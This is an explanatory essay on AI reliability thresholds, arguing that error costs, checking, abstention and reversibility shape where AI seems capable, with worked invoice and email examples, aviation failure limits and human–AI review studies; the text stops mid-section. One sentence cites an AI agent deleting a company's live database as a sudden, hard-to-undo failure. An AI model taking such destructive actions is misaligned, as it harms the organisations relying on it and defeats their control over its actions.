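# Reliability thresholds, error tolerance and how capable AI appears

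## The argument and the terms it uses

A reliability threshold is the share of attempts that an AI system must get right before it is worth using for a particular task. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who asks for ten ideas can ignore the bad ones, but a passenger in a driverless car can't ignore a driving error. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, spread quickly into drafting and brainstorming, and much more slowly into work where almost every output has to be right. According to the threshold argument, much of this pattern comes from the consequences of errors, and AI's skill may be considerably more even across tasks than its adoption suggests.

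### One system, two jobs

A hypothetical company uses one AI system for two jobs (the figures here are illustrative). In marketing, the system suggests slogans, and 95% of them are usable. In accounts, it pays suppliers' invoices, and 95% of the payments reach the right supplier in the right amount.

Reading a slogan takes ten cents' worth of a copywriter's time, and a usable one saves her $2 of work. The system therefore breaks even if one slogan in twenty is usable, and nineteen in twenty are. For the invoices, suppose a clerk processes each one for $4 and never errs, while the system runs for free but each wrong payment costs $200 to trace and recover. Over 1,000 invoices, the clerk costs $4,000, while the system makes 50 wrong payments, which cost $10,000. The system would cost less than the clerk only if it made fewer than 20 wrong payments, which means a success rate above 98%.

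The marketing people conclude that the system is very able, and the accountants conclude that it is unfit for serious work. Both departments describe their experience correctly. The system is 95% reliable in both, which is ninety percentage points above the threshold for marketing and three below the threshold for accounting.

Marketing also needs only one good slogan and is almost certain to find one among ten, whereas the chance that ten invoices in a row all go through correctly is about 60%, if errors are independent. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as when a single correct proof settles a research question. Coey adds that people who judge AI by its best results see fast progress, while people who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks.

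The contrast appears in *Exploring the AI Solution Space* (2024), a designer's blog post that sorted uses of AI by how much accuracy they need and how much control the user keeps. It put AI-drafted email at the undemanding end, since the user can edit the draft or decline to send it, and self-driving cars at the demanding end. *95% is Not All You Need*, by Bryan and Gans, uses decision theory to develop a similar idea. It disputes the "95% Rule", the conventional belief that AI comes into use once it reaches a threshold accuracy. In their model, use also depends on the stakes, the cost of checking and what other information is available, so a highly accurate system may go unused. Fong, the paper's discussant, noted that this can happen even if the AI is free. Bryan and Gans's objection rules out a single threshold for every job, but not one that varies with the stakes and the cost of checking.

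### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The share of attempts at a task that come out right; the error rate is one minus this | 950 of 1,000 invoices come out right: success rate 95%, error rate 5% |
| Skill | A system's success rate on a task when every error counts the same | 95% on slogans and 95% on invoices is equal skill |
| Reliability | How seldom a system fails under the conditions of actual use | A system handles 95% of clean test invoices but only 85% of the smudged scans that suppliers really send |
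| Error cost | The loss that one wrong output causes when someone acts on it | $200 to recover a payment to the wrong supplier |
| Error tolerance | How high an error rate a use can bear and still be worthwhile, given error costs, checks and remedies | Marketing can bear nineteen bad slogans in twenty; accounts can bear one bad payment in fifty |
| Required accuracy, or the threshold | The lowest success rate at which using the system beats the alternative | 5% for the slogans, 98% for the invoices |
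| Nine | One tenfold cut in the error rate: 90% is one nine, 99% two, 99.9% three | Wrong payments fall from 50 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 |
| Apparent capability | How able a system seems, judged by where it proves useful | High in marketing and low in accounts |

Percentages can hide how much the error rate has fallen, and counting in nines corrects this. Going from 95% to 98% reliability removes three of every five errors, though it looks like a gain of only three points. In nines (minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate), it is a step from about 1.3 to about 1.7.

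Researchers do not all use the word "reliability" in the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. It divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency (the same outcome when the agent repeats a task), robustness (steady performance when wording or conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limits on the harm that a failure does). The paper argues that all four are independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one very reliable within its range. *New Paper*, an accompanying post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, says that accuracy concerns the rate of failures, while reliability concerns their nature. This sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which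 a reliable system is one that seldom fails.

A success rate is also an average, so it can hide a model's weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model has the answer to, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more over longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A walker who can tolerate no more than 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though its 5-metre average looks safe. Similarly, two tasks with the same measured success rate may feel quite different to people who rely on the model for them, if the measurement gave the weak spots too little weight.

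### Uneven skill and uneven usefulness

AI's unevenness is usually called jaggedness, a word that covers two different things. Jaggedness of skill means that success rates differ from task to task when every error counts the same. Jaggedness of usefulness means that a system is worth using for some tasks and not for others. In the company above, the system has even skill but jagged usefulness. The reverse can also happen. A system that gets 70% of slogans and 99% of invoices right has very uneven skill, but both departments would keep it because it clears both thresholds.

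Jaggedness of skill certainly exists, and some of the clearest cases have nothing to do with the consequences of errors. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner described several leading models from the year before that scored around 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions that a web search won't answer. The same models struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice, a task where mistakes cost nobody money.

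The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with management consultants. Ethan Mollick, one of the team, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a term for the way AI does some work incredibly well and other work incredibly badly, in a pattern that has little to do with which tasks people find hard. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, helped to spread the related phrase "jagged intelligence". The frontier originally described what AI can do, but the experiment measured people working with AI. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, AI improved workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks inside the frontier and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside it. That fall reflects both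 the system's mistakes and the workers' failure to catch answers that looked credible.

MIT Sloan defines the frontier by AI's strengths and weaknesses "relative to human performance", a measure that gives different results from a plain success rate. Suppose the copywriter finds half of her own slogans usable, and a more realistic clerk pays 99.5% of invoices correctly. The system scores 95% in both jobs, but it is far ahead of the copywriter and behind the clerk. Anyone who calls an AI system's skill "even" therefore needs to say what they are measuring it against. The threshold argument uses the plain success rate and includes human performance separately, as part of the alternative that the system has to beat.

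### The argument step by step

1. An AI system is useful for a task only if its success rate clears the task's required accuracy.
2. Required accuracy differs widely between tasks.
3. Once a system is fairly good, further nines come slowly.
4. Therefore a system's usefulness can be very uneven even where its skill is even.

The first premise is close to a definition, though slightly idealised. Gans builds it into his model, in which using AI is worthwhile only while the expected error stays below a cutoff. The cutoff is higher when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Real organisations can also split the work, for example by giving the system routine invoices and a clerk the unusual ones, so the threshold is less sharp in practice, though it still exists.

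Evidence for the second premise comes from both ends of the scale. At the strict end, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They think AI agents that work unsupervised on high-stakes tasks would need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before unreliability stopped mattering. At the lenient end, they allow a reliability "discount" for tools whose output a person reviews, and a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible.

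Ordinary users seem to draw similar lines. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries in September 2024. Of the 170 who answered both relevant questions, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" in the AI tools they use for work, compared with 8.8% for tools in their personal lives. Including those who answered "very important", the shares were about 67% and 33%. This support is modest because the survey did not define "accuracy" and recorded what people said they want, not the error rates they tolerate. Work and personal life also each include both high-stakes and low-stakes tasks.

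The third premise, that nines of reliability come slowly, is the one future evidence could most easily undermine. Its best-known form is the "march of nines", Karpathy's claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. A wide spread of thresholds is enough to make usefulness uneven at any one moment, but the unevenness lasts only if nines come slowly. If they came quickly, a system that was good enough for slogans this year would be good enough for invoices the next, and the unevenness would hardly be worth explaining.

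The conclusion is only that usefulness *can* be uneven where skill is even. How much of the unevenness people see arises this way is a separate question, and the argument has a weaker and a stronger version.

### The strong and the moderate version

The strong version of the argument is that the consequences of errors explain nearly all the unevenness, so if every mistake were equally serious, AI would seem about as able in one task as in another. The moderate version is that they explain a good part of it, and the rest comes from real differences in skill and from causes that have little to do with either. The strong version is much easier to refute, because any task that AI does badly even though mistakes matter little, such as the crossing lines, counts against it. The moderate version would fail only if differences in skill and those other causes accounted for the pattern of use, and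 the consequences of errors added next to nothing.

People often mix the two kinds of explanation. In One Useful Thing, Mollick lists three main weaknesses that hold AI back: AI vision is not good enough at reading medical images to replace doctors, chatbots are too agreeable to replace therapists, and hallucinations (false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence) are rarer than before but still rule out tasks that need 100% accuracy. The first two are shortfalls of skill, while the third is a threshold claim, because the same rate of false statements would be harmless in a brainstorm.

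Some cases are hard to classify. Mollick describes a team that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years, and the system was more accurate than human reviewers. However, it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick thinks they still prevent full automation. A defender of the strong version can say that medicine requires such high reliability that even these few errors matter. But the system could not request unpublished data at all, which looks more like a missing ability than a mistake with serious consequences.

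Other causes involve neither skill nor the consequences of errors. Recruiting patients for clinical trials takes time, however good the AI that proposed the drug. Lizka, in *Lizka's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds slow adoption and rules that require a human lawyer, teacher or driver, and worries that people think too exclusively about raw performance. Lizka says these categories overlap, since difficulty verifying outputs both slows adoption and helps justify rules that protect human jobs. Toner gives different reasons to expect lasting jaggedness, including context that nobody can paste into a model, adversaries who try to make it fail, and physical work, but she does not list the consequences of errors.

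The main alternative to the threshold argument is that AI first masters tasks that are easy to check, because developers can train a model on results that a computer can mark right or wrong. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* starts from the fact that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Toner uses the same idea to explain why AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and coding than in business strategy and event planning.

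## How the cost of an error sets the accuracy a task needs

Suppose a company acts on everything an AI system produces, without checking any of it. Each right output gains the company an amount B and each wrong one loses it an amount C, both compared with not using the system at all. If p is the success rate, the average output is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is above zero when

p > C / (B + C).

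The fraction on the right is the required accuracy. It depends only on the ratio of C to B, and the system has to produce more than C/B right outputs for each wrong one. The table applies the formula to three jobs, with invented figures. The invoices are larger than in the earlier example, and the company loses $2,000 on a wrong payment because it seldom gets all the money back.

| Job | Gain from a right output (B) | Loss from a wrong one (C) | Required accuracy | Right outputs needed per wrong one |
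|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a slogan | $2 | $0.10 | about 5% | 0.05 |
| Answering a customer's email | $3 | $50 | about 94% | about 17 |
| Paying an invoice | $4 | $2,000 | 99.8% | 500 |

A system that gets 95% of each job right gains about $1.90 per slogan and 35 cents per email but loses about $96 per invoice.

The gain from a right output (B) is nearly the same in all three jobs, but the loss from a wrong one (C) varies by a factor of 20,000. When C is much larger than B, the highest error rate a job can tolerate is roughly B/C, so each tenfold rise in C adds about one nine to the required accuracy, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

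The company does not need to know the precise cost of an error in the slogans or the invoices. Even if a wrong payment lost only $1,000, the 95% system would lose $46 per invoice. For the emails, a small difference in that cost matters. If a bad reply costs $60 instead of $50, the system goes from earning 35 cents per email to losing 15. Few companies know the cost of an annoyed customer to within $10, so two sensible managers could disagree about whether the same system works for the same emails.

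Doctors have reasoned this way since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer brought the threshold idea into medicine (*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*). The threshold is how likely a disease must be before treating the patient does more good than harm. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same fraction in another form. A doctor may treat malaria on a fairly weak suspicion, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

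*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) stated the general rule that a classifier should choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) applied similar reasoning to planning. It used the business case to work out how well a model must perform, and then used that requirement to judge how hard the project will be.

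### Smooth gains in skill, sudden gains in use

The next table shows what an average output is worth in each of the three jobs as the same system improves.

| Success rate | Slogan | Customer email | Invoice payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$1.79 | −$2.30 | −$196.40 |
| 95% | +$1.90 | +$0.35 | −$96.20 |
| 99% | +$1.98 | +$2.47 | −$16.04 |
| 99.9% | +$2.00 | +$2.95 | +$2.00 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four of every five wrong payments, but the accountants still can't use the system, and they would notice no improvement until accuracy passed 99.8%. A company that pays 10,000 invoices a month would then switch from giving the system none of them to giving it all of them, after accuracy rose by a fraction of a percentage point.

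The decision to use the system changes abruptly at 99.8% accuracy, but the profit from using it grows smoothly from zero at that point. Companies with different error costs will switch at different times, so total use across an economy may rise quite gradually even if each company switches overnight. Still, anyone who judges AI by what it does in their own office will tend to see long periods of no progress and then a leap, regardless of how the underlying skill changes.

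A buyer also has to verify that the system is accurate enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a standard rule of thumb for this. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below q, someone has to audit about 3/q outputs and find no errors. For the invoices, where q is 0.2%, that means auditing about 1,500 payments and finding no errors. A system could therefore be accurate enough for some time before anyone had the evidence to trust it.

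### Measured against a person

The choice is seldom between an AI system and nothing. Usually a person does the job already, and people make mistakes too. Let the person's error rate be h and the system's e. Let the system save w per task in wages and running costs, and let a wrong output cost C whoever produced it. The system's extra errors then cost (e − h) × C per task on average, so the system beats the person when

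e − h < w / C.

Suppose a clerk gets 0.5% of payments wrong and a system saves $4 per invoice (again, invented figures). If a wrong payment costs $200, the system may err on up to 2.5% of invoices. At $2,000 it may err on 0.7%, and at $20,000 on 0.52%. The required accuracy rises from 97.5% to 99.3% to 99.48%, but it never exceeds the clerk's 99.5%, however much an error costs. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 99.8% if the clerk never errs.

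On this reasoning, AI has to be about as good as the people who do the work now, which can be a much lower bar than the near-perfection people often say serious work requires. It has to be better than they are only if it costs more to run than they do, because w is then negative and greater accuracy has to make up the difference. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language model use in computer security, includes a related effect, in which a system that leaves more effort to the human analyst must be more accurate to pay for itself.

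A manager who can't estimate the cost of an error can instead solve the inequality for C. Lijo, an independent researcher, calls the result the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra error rate. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

Lijo applies this to the experiment with consultants that introduced the phrase "jagged frontier", using the one task the researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. AI therefore saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that condition, which seems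 reasonable, since a company that follows bad strategic advice will lose more than an hour. But nobody acted on the answers in the experiment, so the actual time lost to an error is unknown.

The same arithmetic works case by case when a system can pass difficult cases to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the rule that the system should hand over a case when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the handover cost to the error cost. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, point out that the handover cost isn't fixed, because experts have limited capacity and each extra case delays the others. In their model, the best policy lets the system handle riskier cases itself as the backlog grows, so the accuracy required for the same task can be lower on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning.

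### Errors of different kinds

Real errors vary in how much harm they do, but the formula treats them all as equally harmful. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how much this matters in simulated teams, where the researchers could control both how often a system erred and how much harm its errors did. In one simulation, a coordinator assigned twelve workers to tasks by guessing which hidden rule each worker followed. The researchers gave the coordinator wrong guesses at known rates and compared the results with those of letting workers choose their own tasks.

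In the worker simulation, the coordinator had to guess right 65.5% of the time to be better than nothing when a bad assignment only wasted a round, and 77.9% of the time when it put the worker out of action for several rounds. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the break-even accuracy rose from 62.1% when the team had five lives to 84.5% when it had one. These increases are consistent with the formula. In the worker simulation, a version of the formula with one fitted number per cost level explained at least 99.8% of the variation in results when accuracy was above 50%.

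Beaumaster and Schrater then replaced the artificial errors with those of trained classifiers. The classifiers were right only 42% to 53% of the time, which is below the break-even point at every cost level, yet using them was better than doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and cost. Fewer than 0.4% of their mistakes could put a worker out of action. The C in the formula therefore has to be the average cost of the errors a particular system actually makes. An email system that misspells names and one that promises refunds to the wrong people might have the same success rate, but only the first would be worth keeping.

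*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that assigns real-world costs to the performance of delivery robots, shows how much the cost of an error can vary within one job. Each run earns $3.49. If spoiled food were the only cost, the robot would break even with spoilage on 9.8% of its runs. The break-even rate would be 3.0% if property damage were the only cost, and 0.12% if the only cost were pedestrian injuries at level 3 ("serious") on the standard injury scale.

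The last figure is equivalent to one serious injury in about 830 runs. A company that made 830 deliveries a day could break even while its robots seriously injured about one person a day. The calculation values each injury at about $2,900, which is surely less than the injured person would ask for. Even with a much higher value, the method would produce some rate of injury at which the business was worth running.

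### Losses that do not average out

Averages are a good guide when the same gamble comes up many times and no single loss is ruinous. Suppose an AI system saves $4 per invoice but has a one-in-100,000 chance of sending $300,000 to a fraudster. The expected loss is $3 per invoice, so the system saves a net $1 on average. A corporation that pays a million invoices a year would save $4 million and lose about $3 million to ten or so frauds, for a net gain of about $1 million.

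A small firm that pays 10,000 invoices a year faces the same odds on each invoice. It saves $40,000 a year but has a nearly 10% chance each year of losing $300,000, which might put it out of business. The expected value per invoice is still $1, but if the firm goes bankrupt, it won't collect the later savings needed to offset the fraud. The required accuracy therefore depends on both the size of the loss and who bears it.

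*From Hype to ROI* calculates that, for one high-accuracy model, the gains from adoption would cover a $10.22 million data breach about once every seven years. But a company that suffers a breach in the first year may go out of business before it has gained enough to cover the loss.

Averaging works even less well if errors cluster. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand clerks would rarely do. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 try to work out how a fellow Hanabi player was using hints. Where there was evidence to go on, all three copies were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at the same accuracy, all three would have been wrong only 0.15% of the time. An organisation that estimates C from single mistakes may therefore badly underestimate the cost of a day when many copies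 fail together.

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while the damage from a failure is sudden and hard to reverse, as when an AI agent deletes a company's live database. Because this damage seems to have no upper limit, they say, better average reliability will not affect adoption as long as a catastrophe remains plausible. They want the surrounding software to limit the damage, for example by keeping agents in isolated environments and making their actions reversible.

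The asymmetry is real, but the conclusion about adoption is too strong, and Ang and colleagues support it with general findings about loss aversion rather than data on who adopts AI. People board aircraft even though crashes remain plausible. If C were unlimited, the required accuracy, C/(B + C), would be 100%, which no human worker could meet either. Comparing the system with a person gives a more usable standard. As C grows without limit, w/C shrinks to zero, so the system has to be at least as safe as whoever does the job now. That is demanding, particularly if the system's errors are correlated, but a system can achieve it.

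### Failure limits in aviation

Engineers who build things that can kill people usually set a limit on how often a catastrophic failure may happen and require the design to meet it, rather than weighing crashes against profits.

For large aeroplanes in Europe, each type of catastrophic failure must have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training provider. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The standard for a catastrophic failure is also worded as "extremely improbable", meaning so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole working life of all aeroplanes of that type (Sassofia, 2024).

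The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a target for the whole aircraft, which is that system failures should cause less than one accident per ten million flight hours. That target rests on a judgement about how many accidents are acceptable. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about a hundred possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or less than one per billion flight hours.

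A fixed target can give a different result from averaging. Suppose a flight hour is worth $5,000 in total to everyone involved and a crash costs $2.5 billion. The formula would then allow roughly one crash per 500,000 hours, twenty times as many as the target allows. These figures are invented, and others would give a different ratio, but the target does not change when air travel becomes more profitable.

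The rules also include requirements that don't depend on probability. In the United States, *Section 25.1709*, which covers aircraft wiring, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure, however rare, can cause one. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration, extends the idea to pairs of failures, either of which might go unnoticed for more than one flight.

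Such requirements exist partly because tiny probabilities are hard to verify. By the rule of thumb above, showing a failure rate of one in a billion directly would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, so manufacturers have to argue largely from the design. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) notes that for some systems, such as cabin safety equipment, the odds can't be calculated because evacuations vary too much. The regulator may instead require particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

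There is a good case for treating the worst AI failures in the same way, as a constraint to satisfy before any averaging. The delivery company would first have to keep serious injuries below a fixed limit, and could then weigh spoiled food and broken windows against its revenue. This avoids trading injuries for delivery fees. The decision also no longer depends on a guess at the monetary value of a life, although someone still has to estimate a very small probability.

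The main objection is that any limit above zero also trades lives for convenience, only less openly. That is true, but the people who bear the risk can at least argue about a public limit, unlike a figure in a company's spreadsheet. A more practical danger is that a limit can keep a more dangerous alternative in use. If a regulator bans a system that injures one person per million trips, and the human alternative injures three, the ban causes injuries. A sensible limit therefore has to account for human performance, as the simple formula did.

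*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a looser version for ordinary business software, a "failure budget" that sets a maximum number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests according to the risk class of the use. A credit-decision tool and an internal search assistant that run on the same model would have different budgets. The budget is only partly a constraint because it limits the weighted total, so a system could still offset one grave failure by making fewer minor ones.

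### What people say and do about errors

The formula describes what users should do, which may differ from what they actually do. The survey by Besanson and Todeschini gives some idea of what users say. In it, 300 adults recruited through Prolific, an online panel, rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that AI-powered tools "provide accurate information or outputs", once for work and once for personal life.

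Respondents rated accuracy as more important at work than in personal life, with average answers of 3.86 and 3.08. The comparison is more convincing because the same people answered both questions. Of these, 29 chose the top answer, "extremely important", for work only, and just 3 chose it for personal life only.

When asked whether losing AI tools would significantly affect them, 34.1% of respondents said yes for personal life and 15.3% said yes for work. This difference probably doesn't support the argument, though it fits the idea that people rely most on AI where they are least strict about accuracy. Only the question about personal life gave navigation apps as an example, so many respondents may have been thinking of getting lost.

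*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how people rely on AI when money is at stake, with 577 participants in the United States. Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

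The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams with instructions they wrote themselves. Each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 in this simple calculation. Participants had seen only ten examples and may have doubted their own instructions, so their weaker response may have been reasonable. Because the reward stayed the same throughout, the experiment shows that people react to how often a tool fails, but not whether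 they become stricter when a failure costs more.

The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails where a person would succeed seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). If this holds more widely, users care more about how many errors a tool makes than about its strange pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

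There are two reasons for caution. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, even though the bids hardly moved. In a later, exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five easy-task errors than after seeing five hard-task ones.

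## How checking, abstaining and undoing make errors tolerable

The 99.8% bar for paying invoices applies to a company that acts on every output unchecked, which few companies would do. A clerk could check each payment before it goes out, the system could leave doubtful invoices to the clerk, or the bank could hold payments for a day so that the company can cancel the wrong ones. Each safeguard changes how accurate the system has to be, even though the task and the system stay the same. Error tolerance therefore depends on the whole workflow, including the AI system and the people and software around it, and not just on the task.

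### Checking

Reviewing an output before anyone acts on it pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × error cost > cost of the check.

In the customer email example, a wrong reply costs the company $50 (all figures here are invented). If 5% of replies are wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those, checking a reply saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $50 = $2.25. The company should check its replies if each check costs less than that.

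Suppose a reviewer catches nine errors in ten and each review costs $1. The 95% system then earns $1.60 per email, up from 35 cents without review. The required accuracy falls from about 94% to 75%, so the company could use a much less accurate system. For the $2,000 invoices, the same reviewer lowers the required accuracy only from 99.8% to 98.5%, which the 95% system still can't reach. The reviewer misses one error in ten, and with this system that is still too many for the invoices.

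The formula also gives the error rate below which checking is no longer worth its cost. At $1 a check, that rate is about 2.2% for emails and 0.06% for invoices. As a system improves, review should therefore stop first on the jobs where mistakes cost least.

The 90% figure is doubtful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with an AI system's answers, 60% of which were right. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an AI-written explanation corrected 47.5%, the highest rate among the four conditions. If a reviewer catches 47.5% of errors, checking an email saves $1.19. At 27.5%, it saves 69 cents, which is less than the check costs.

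These rates probably understate what an office reviewer would catch. A participant who rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one counted as a failure, and comparing a bank account number with a supplier's record is easier than solving a logic puzzle. But reviewers in the experiment also overruled correct answers, which the formula leaves out. The people who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5% of the correct ones and scored 48.5% overall, below the 60% they would have scored by agreeing with everything. Only the group with AI-written explanations did better than the system alone, at 72.5%.

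Explanations don't always help reviewers catch mistakes, however. In another of the team's experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding the explanation left accuracy about the same (48.8%) but made people more confident.

People's trust in an AI system can also grow faster than it should. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which updates that made an AI system more accurate could make the human–AI team less accurate, because people came to rely on the system too much. If so, people may catch a smaller share of errors as the error rate falls, and some of the improvement is lost.

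Their own model concerns a subtler mistake, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a one-in-five chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises it to one in two. An AI system that has seen only the same blood test then recommends treatment, which should not change the doctor's estimate. If she treats the recommendation as new evidence of equal strength, she will put the chance at four in five. Amin and colleagues show that when the evidence overlaps moderately, advice from a weak AI system can lead to worse decisions than no advice, and that when it overlaps heavily, it is always better to let either the person or the system decide alone. The same reasoning suggests that a reviewer who only rereads the documents the system used is a weaker safeguard than one who has other information, such as from a phone call to the supplier.

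The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on which stage of the work she reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only finished outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors either, so people have to supervise agents while they run. This supervision takes more effort, which raises the right-hand side of the formula.

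### Abstaining

Checking every output is wasteful if most of them are fine. A system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can hand those cases to a person and deal with the rest itself. If a handover costs d and a wrong answer costs C, a system with probability p of being right should answer only when the expected loss from answering, (1 − p) × C, is less than d. That gives

p > 1 − d / C.

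Under Chow's rule, a system should hand a case over when the expected cost of acting on its own answer exceeds the cost of the handover. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to read one. *Act or Escalate?* uses the same rule for handovers. If a clerk charges $4 per invoice and a wrong payment costs $2,000, the system should pay an invoice itself only if it is more than 99.8% likely to be right.

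That is the same bar as before, but it now applies to each invoice separately, which can make a large difference. Suppose the 95% system is right 99.9% of the time on 90% of invoices and 51% of the time on the other 10%, which are perhaps handwritten or in an unfamiliar currency, so that its average is still 95%. Nine invoices in ten clear the bar if the system can tell the two kinds apart, but none do if it can't, because it then has to treat its answer on every invoice as 95% likely to be right.

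| Who pays 10,000 invoices | Wrong payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk pays all of them | 0 | $40,000 |
| The system pays all of them | about 499 | about $998,000 |
| The system pays the 9,000 easy ones, the clerk the rest | about 9 | about $22,000 |

The system has to recognise at least 98% of the hard invoices, though. If more than about 18 of the 1,000 slip in among the easy ones, its accuracy on the invoices it handles falls below 99.8%. Abstention moves the need for reliability from paying invoices to knowing which ones to pay. That skill depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right.

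Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how abstention can help. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, an AI system was right 60% of the time, and people who saw its probabilities for each option were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers then calculated that the score would have been 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. They based this on answers they already had, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that the system's probabilities were a better guide to when to trust it than people's judgement was.

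A system can also abstain without estimating its own confidence, by following fixed rules about which cases to hand over. A driverless car that stops and contacts a remote operator for help may use either method.

### What it is worth to know the weak spots

Gans's model of artificial jagged intelligence, which describes a bridge with pylons of knowledge and planks of guesswork, also quantifies the benefit of knowing which answers to trust. In the full model, the pylons are placed at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, so the average gap between them is 1/λ. The expected error of a guess, measured as a variance, is zero at a pylon and largest halfway between two. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

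Spans of 2 and 8 metres have an average length of 5 metres, but the span under a random point on the bridge averages 6.8 metres because longer spans cover more of the bridge. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the pylons stand at random, the average gap is 1/λ and the gap around a random question averages exactly twice that, or 2/λ. The average error is a sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ).

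Gans calls the most error a user can tolerate the stakes parameter, q. An answer is worth 1 − (expected error)/q, where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and 0 the value of not using AI. A "blind" user, who can't tell good answers from bad, has to accept all of them or none. She should adopt the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ), the average error she will meet. If she estimated that error from the average gap, she would get half the true figure and might adopt a system that harms her.

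A calibrated user sees the expected error of each answer and uses only answers whose expected error is within her tolerance. Putting numbers into Gans's formulas gives the average value per question for each kind of user.

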